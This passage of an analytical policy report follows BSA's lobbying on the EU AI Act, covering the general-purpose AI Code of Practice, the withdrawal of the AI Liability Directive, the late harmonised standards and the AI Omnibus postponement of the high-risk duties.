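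Articles 51 and 52 govern which models count as posing "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Under Article 55, the developers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties apply whether or not a customer puts the model to a high-risk use.

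Almost a year after the deal, Thomas Boué described the Act rather differently in a comment to Economist Impact, which BSA reproduced on 27 November 2024. He praised an approach that recognises risks across the supply chain "rather than regulating the underlying models". He gave the example of a company that licenses a model and introduces bias by refining it on its own data, and said, "This is what the act is targeting."

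That is wrong as a description of the whole Act. The most charitable reading is that he meant only the rules for high-risk uses, which do work roughly as he described. The Act's duties for models were already law, though they would not apply until August 2025. BSA knew about them, since its comments on the first draft of the code explaining them are dated the day after it reproduced his remark. His supermarket example shows how a company's own hiring records can add bias, but it omits that the model the company licensed can add bias too.

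### The GPAI Code of Practice

The code gives developers a way to show compliance with the duties for models. Thirteen independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, with contributions from more than 1,000 organisations and individuals. In its November comments, BSA (2024) asked them to limit copyright duties to training data under a developer's control and to avoid overly burdensome transparency requirements. It also wanted risk assessments and audits to be voluntary, but Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks. The article does not expressly require outside audits, so BSA had a stronger case on those.

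BSA commented again in March 2025, challenging obligations it thought went beyond the Act and asking for more flexibility. Civil society groups thought the same draft was too weak. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), CDT objected that the draft's list of selected systemic risks left out discrimination and threats to privacy, although the Act's recitals mention both. A developer following such a list might not check its model for the bias that later affected the supermarket's applicants.

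The final code came out on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Andrews writes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories agree to keep a standard form documenting each model. Authorities must request the information meant for them and state their legal basis. Signatories also promise not to get around paywalls when collecting training data, and to plan for when a model might exceed their highest risk levels.

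Valembois responded for BSA the same day. He welcomed better protection for trade secrets, more flexibility in how companies comply, closer alignment with the Act, and a reference to the copyright exception for text and data mining, which lets companies analyse protected works unless the owner objects (BSA, 2025). He called some remaining provisions "concerning" but did not identify them. CCIA Europe was much less satisfied. It said the code still placed a disproportionate burden on developers and that the copyright chapter had got worse, according to Stieffatre's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*.

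Lawmakers resented some of the changes that industry liked. Andrews reports that five members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators on the Act, complained of last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. They said most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on the changes. Benifei said developers had "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse not to follow the code.

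By 1 August, the day before the duties for models began to apply, BSA (2025) had made its remaining objections more specific. It called parts of the copyright and systemic-risk chapters "complex and burdensome". It still opposed using computing power to decide which models count as general-purpose, and said the template for the public summary of training data required more detail than companies could practically disclose. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties against new models a year later, and gains it for older ones in August 2027, according to the timetable in IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

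The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. Five of them were BSA members in July 2026: Cohere, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and ServiceNow. Cohere and OpenAI were not yet members when BSA led the 2022 campaign against including general-purpose AI in the Act. OpenAI joined in July 2024 and Cohere during the preceding year (BSA, 2024). The absence of the other 39 members means little, since many of them sell software built on other companies' models and don't have the duties the code covers. The five accepted all three chapters, including the two that BSA had called burdensome. They may have agreed with BSA and still signed, because the Commission had promised signatories less paperwork than companies that prove their compliance in other ways.

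## How much compliance, and how soon

After negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, BSA's Matteo Quattrocchi congratulated the EU institutions and said the remaining technical details would be "fundamental for how AI is developed and deployed" (BSA, 2023). The member states' deputy ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. In BSA's *AI Act Helps Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrocchi then praised the law for matching duties to each company's role, but he was concerned about its "ambitious timeline" for compliance and for the guidelines meant to help companies comply. CCIA Europe was blunter, saying many of the rules remained unclear and could slow down new AI products, according to Mangin in *AI Act, several sectoral organisations stress importance of ensuring proper implementation*.

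Neither BSA statement quotes Boué, and he seems to have published no reaction of his own to the deal or to the Act's final adoption later in 2024.

Companies had two years from August 2024 to prepare for most of the high-risk duties. The timeline was tight because, during the same two years, officials and standards bodies had to write the guidance that companies would use to prepare.

### The AI Liability Directive

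BSA's other complaint was that EU laws overlap. In early 2025, it made this complaint mainly about the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had proposed on 28 September 2022. The AI Act sets out what companies must do to prevent harm, while the directive dealt with court claims after harm has occurred, when the injured person has no contract to rely on.

Suppose a bank's scoring system wrongly rejects a shop owner's loan application and she loses her business. To win compensation, she might have to prove that the bank or the software's developer was at fault and that this caused the rejection. Most of the evidence would be in records she can't see. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, which summarizes the proposal's history, describes two changes that would have helped her. National courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system that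 may have caused damage, and could have presumed the causal link unless the company disproved it. She would normally still have had to show fault, and national law would still have decided whether she could claim for this kind of loss.

BSA criticized the proposal twice in January 2025, both times as part of a coalition. In a joint statement on 17 January, BSA and seven other groups called the directive an unnecessary layer of complexity. They also warned that Europe invests €270 billion a year less than the United States in AI research and innovation. That figure appears to come from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, where it covers all research and innovation, so it is weak evidence about AI and irrelevant to liability.

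On 29 January, BSA (2025) and other associations asked the EU to withdraw the directive altogether. They argued that:

- existing liability and consumer law made its added value unclear;
- the EU should first apply and assess its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software;
- companies were already dealing with the AI Act, the GDPR and several other digital laws, many of which had yet to take effect;
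- new rules could disrupt the contracts in which businesses agree who pays when something goes wrong.

The second argument is the best of these, since the revised directive makes producers pay for damage from defective products without proof of fault. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not help the shop owner. It also applies only from December 2026, so assessing its effects first would have taken years. The argument about contracts is weaker because a contract between the bank and the developer can settle which of them ultimately pays, but the shop owner is not a party to it.

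In Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* (2025), Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, the directive's lead negotiator in Parliament, argued for keeping the directive. He argued that liability rules apply after harm occurs, so they don't require companies to redesign anything. He also thought existing law dealt poorly with bias and opaque systems, and that large technology companies were shifting risk onto smaller firms further down the supply chain. A common liability regime could make each company responsible for harm contribute its share. Companies would still have faced some costs. Zenner accepted that they would probably need insurance. They would also have had to keep records and answer disclosure orders.

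Parliament's research service went further than Zenner in a study of 19 September 2024. It recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software, and combining liability for fault with some strict liability, under which a company pays even if it did nothing wrong. It also preferred a regulation to a directive, because a regulation would apply directly in every member state, while separate national rules could fragment the market. The study supported the directive's aim but not the Commission's text. Its reasoning also counters the industry's argument about complexity, since without common rules a company faces 27 national systems of liability.

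The Commission announced the withdrawal in its work programme for 2025, less than two weeks after the coalition's call, and gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason. It had presumably been preparing the programme for longer than that, so the January call was probably not decisive. The industry also had allies in Parliament, whose internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025. The Commission formally withdrew the directive in October.

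### Boué on the missing "user manual"

By then BSA had extended its complaint to EU digital law in general. In its policy paper *Implementing the EU's Simplification Vision* (30 July 2025), it objected to inconsistent terms and redundant duties, and asked the Commission to "prioritize implementation, not more regulation".

Boué later gave a good example of real duplication when he noted that a company hit by a cyberattack may have to report the same incident separately under cybersecurity, financial and data protection law. Cutting three reports to one saves work and need not reduce anyone's protection. Withdrawing the liability directive was different, because the directive would have given claimants help they did not otherwise have.

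Boué complained most fully about the AI Act's timing in October 2025, in "EU: Master of Frameworks", a post on BSA's blog. The Commission had just presented two strategies, one to get companies and public bodies to use AI and one for using it in science. Boué wrote that Europe had an "expanding library of frameworks on AI" while businesses were "still waiting on a user manual".

Boué's post opens by mistakenly placing the strategies "less than a year" after the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The gap was more than fourteen months. The error doesn't weaken his argument, because a longer wait makes the missing guidance look worse.

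His adoption figures are a bigger problem. According to Boué, only 13.5% of EU companies used AI in 2024, against a target of 75% for 2030. But the target, as lawmakers wrote it in 2022, also counts companies that use cloud computing or big data. He added that "fewer than one in five" small firms used AI, which is also true of companies as a whole. Figures from 2024 also can't show much about the Act's effect, because none of its duties applied until February 2025. Uncertainty about future duties may still have discouraged some companies from using AI. Zenner, who wanted more regulation of liability than BSA did, also thought companies were hesitating because they could not tell whether their products were high-risk.

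Boué was right about the guidance for general-purpose AI. The code of practice and the Commission's guidelines both came out in July 2025, only weeks before the duties for models began to apply.

He was also right that many member states had not named the authorities that would enforce the Act. The deadline was 2 August 2025. A month later, the Commission's list included only seven of the 27 countries, according to ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025). Germany was among those missing, and Kroet (2025) reported that its regulators and consumer groups were urging the government to act. By 17 June 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu counted only nine countries that had designated both required types of authority, twelve that had partly done so, and six that had designated none.

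In the post, Boué asked for guidance "well before the deadline", predictable enforcement across borders, and "the courage to adjust when rules collide", but not for a postponement. But he mocked the Commission's insistence that there would be "no stopping the clock", saying it left many companies wondering what time they should be keeping. In its press release on the strategies, which quoted Valembois, BSA hinted more strongly that it wanted a delay by pointing out that the Commission had not yet planned a grace period.

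### Why the standards were late

The guidance missing for high-risk systems was mainly a set of technical standards. For example, the Act requires these systems to be accurate enough for their purpose but does not specify how to measure accuracy in a hiring tool. A harmonised standard can supply the method. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the standard, and the European Commission checks whether it reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

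Adam Leon Smith's newsletter, adamleonsmith, lists several causes of the delay. The standards were complex and the timetable was short from the start. One of the largest and most varied committees in European standardisation had to reach consensus. Parts of the Act also had no counterpart in existing international standards, so the committee could not simply adapt those standards.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. If a draft passed its public consultation, they would publish it without the usual final vote and address the consultation comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They called this exceptional and temporary. The change gave companies a standard to work with sooner, but they may have to adjust again when the next version comes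 out.

The first standard for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to keep its systems in line with the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, when companies would have had no harmonised standard to rely on.

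### From a conditional start to fixed dates

Several governments pressed for a delay before the Commission gave way. Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said in October 2025 that companies lacked the standards and guidelines they needed: "It's our fault if we're not ready". Stieffatre reported in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* that the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal also supported a pause.

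On 19 November, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, under which the high-risk duties would start only after it had confirmed that standards or other suitable support were available. Companies would then have six months to comply for Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, and twelve months for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Without that confirmation, CMS explains, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. If the Commission had confirmed the support for hiring tools on 1 March 2027, for example, their providers would have had to comply from 1 September. If it had still not confirmed the support in June, the December date would have applied.

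Boué welcomed the plan the same day. In BSA's *Digital Omnibus Moves EU Digital Regulation in the Right Direction* (2025), he said the Commission had taken steps to provide "more predictable implementation pathways", though he wanted further refinement. A week later, in the BSA blog post *Big Answers to Big Questions*, he described the link to standards as a long-standing and "much welcome" request from industry. He wrote that the clock "won't start ticking on new obligations until the necessary guidance is in ...".

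The Commission's proposal differed slightly from that, because the rules would have applied from the final dates even without guidance. The start date would also have depended on a future decision, making it less predictable than one set in the law. Companies would have known the latest possible date but might have had only six months' notice of the actual one.

Parliament and Council removed the condition and kept the latest dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the AI Omnibus, sets those dates. Cooley's *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (2025) gives the original high-risk dates.

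| Duties | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final start |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | Six months after confirmation, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after confirmation, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
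| Marking AI-generated content, newer systems | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |

The last two rows concern watermarking, which here means the duty of providers to mark audio, images, video and text as synthetic in a way that software can detect. Only systems already on the market got an extension, of just four months.

Industry got the longest delay on offer but lost the guarantee Boué had praised. The duties will apply in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are still missing. According to a recital in the Omnibus, the Commission is to have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but the start date does not depend on that.

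Lawmakers did come close to meeting one of Boué's October requests. They told the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the high-risk rules fit with existing product law, a year before the duties for those products begin. The Commission objected in a statement in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), warning that such an early deadline might make the guidelines less reliable.

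### The case against waiting

The most obvious objection to the delay is that it leaves people without the Act's protection for longer. A job applicant ranked by an AI tool in 2027 will still have rights under discrimination and data protection law. But for sixteen months longer than planned, the Act will not require the tool's provider to manage its risks, check its training data or design it for human oversight.

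For some systems the effect may last much longer. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. Under the Omnibus, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling the same type and model. So a hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have come under the rules on the original timetable, but may now stay outside them for years. Systems intended for use by public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Business software changes often, so many products should eventually come under the rules, but how many depends on what counts as a significant change.

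Belgium raised a similar concern about watermarking. It supported the Omnibus overall and accepted that marking was technically difficult, but regretted the delay because deepfakes pose a risk to individuals.

Delay can also reward governments and companies that prepare slowly. CDT Europe, a digital rights group, called the debate about a pause a "vicious circle", because governments that expect a postponement have less reason to appoint their authorities, and the missing authorities then become a reason to postpone. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. By then, companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that companies betting on a delay had saved.

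The reply is that companies could not be expected to follow standards that did not exist. Without them, each provider would have had to work out for itself what the law required, and might have had to redo the work later. Lawmakers accepted this, writing in the Omnibus that the late standards and missing authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected and risked raising costs significantly.

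This is a strong argument for postponing the technical requirements, but the Omnibus postponed much more, including the duty of some deployers to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights. That duty depends far less on technical standards, and BSA itself had called for mandatory impact assessments in 2021. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for such duties and delayed only the rest. That would have protected people sooner but made the timetable more complicated.

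### BSA's verdict on the Omnibus

By spring 2026, BSA was less worried about the dates than about the rest of the Omnibus. On 18 March, Valembois said in BSA's *EU AI Simplification Risks Missing the Mark* (2026) that lawmakers were diluting the proposal, and warned against "blanket requirements that simply add red tape". On 13 April, BSA joined a broad coalition that asked for a quick agreement centred on simplification.

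The agreement came on 7 May. In BSA's *EU AI Simplification Effort Falls Short of Commission's Ambition* (2026), Valembois said that the agreement "dilutes or reverses many of those measures" and that the only real simplifications left were the grace period for high-risk systems and the exemption for machinery. The release does not quote Boué. CCIA Europe was similarly critical, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

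Valembois gave no examples of the diluted measures, but two provisions fit his description. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring companies to ensure that their staff understand AI. The final law still requires companies to help staff learn about it, but not to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The Commission had also wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that they consider exempt from the high-risk rules. Lawmakers kept the requirement and cut only two items from the information providers must submit. Dropping it would have simplified the law but weakened oversight, because registration is one of the few ways authorities can find out that a company has exempted itself.

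His count was also a little harsh. The final law lets providers and deployers of many more systems use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary. BSA had singled out that measure for praise in November. But the machinery exemption is smaller than it sounds, because the Commission must write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

Valembois said the EU needed "to do more and better" and looked to the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's wider review of EU digital laws, for the next round of simplification.
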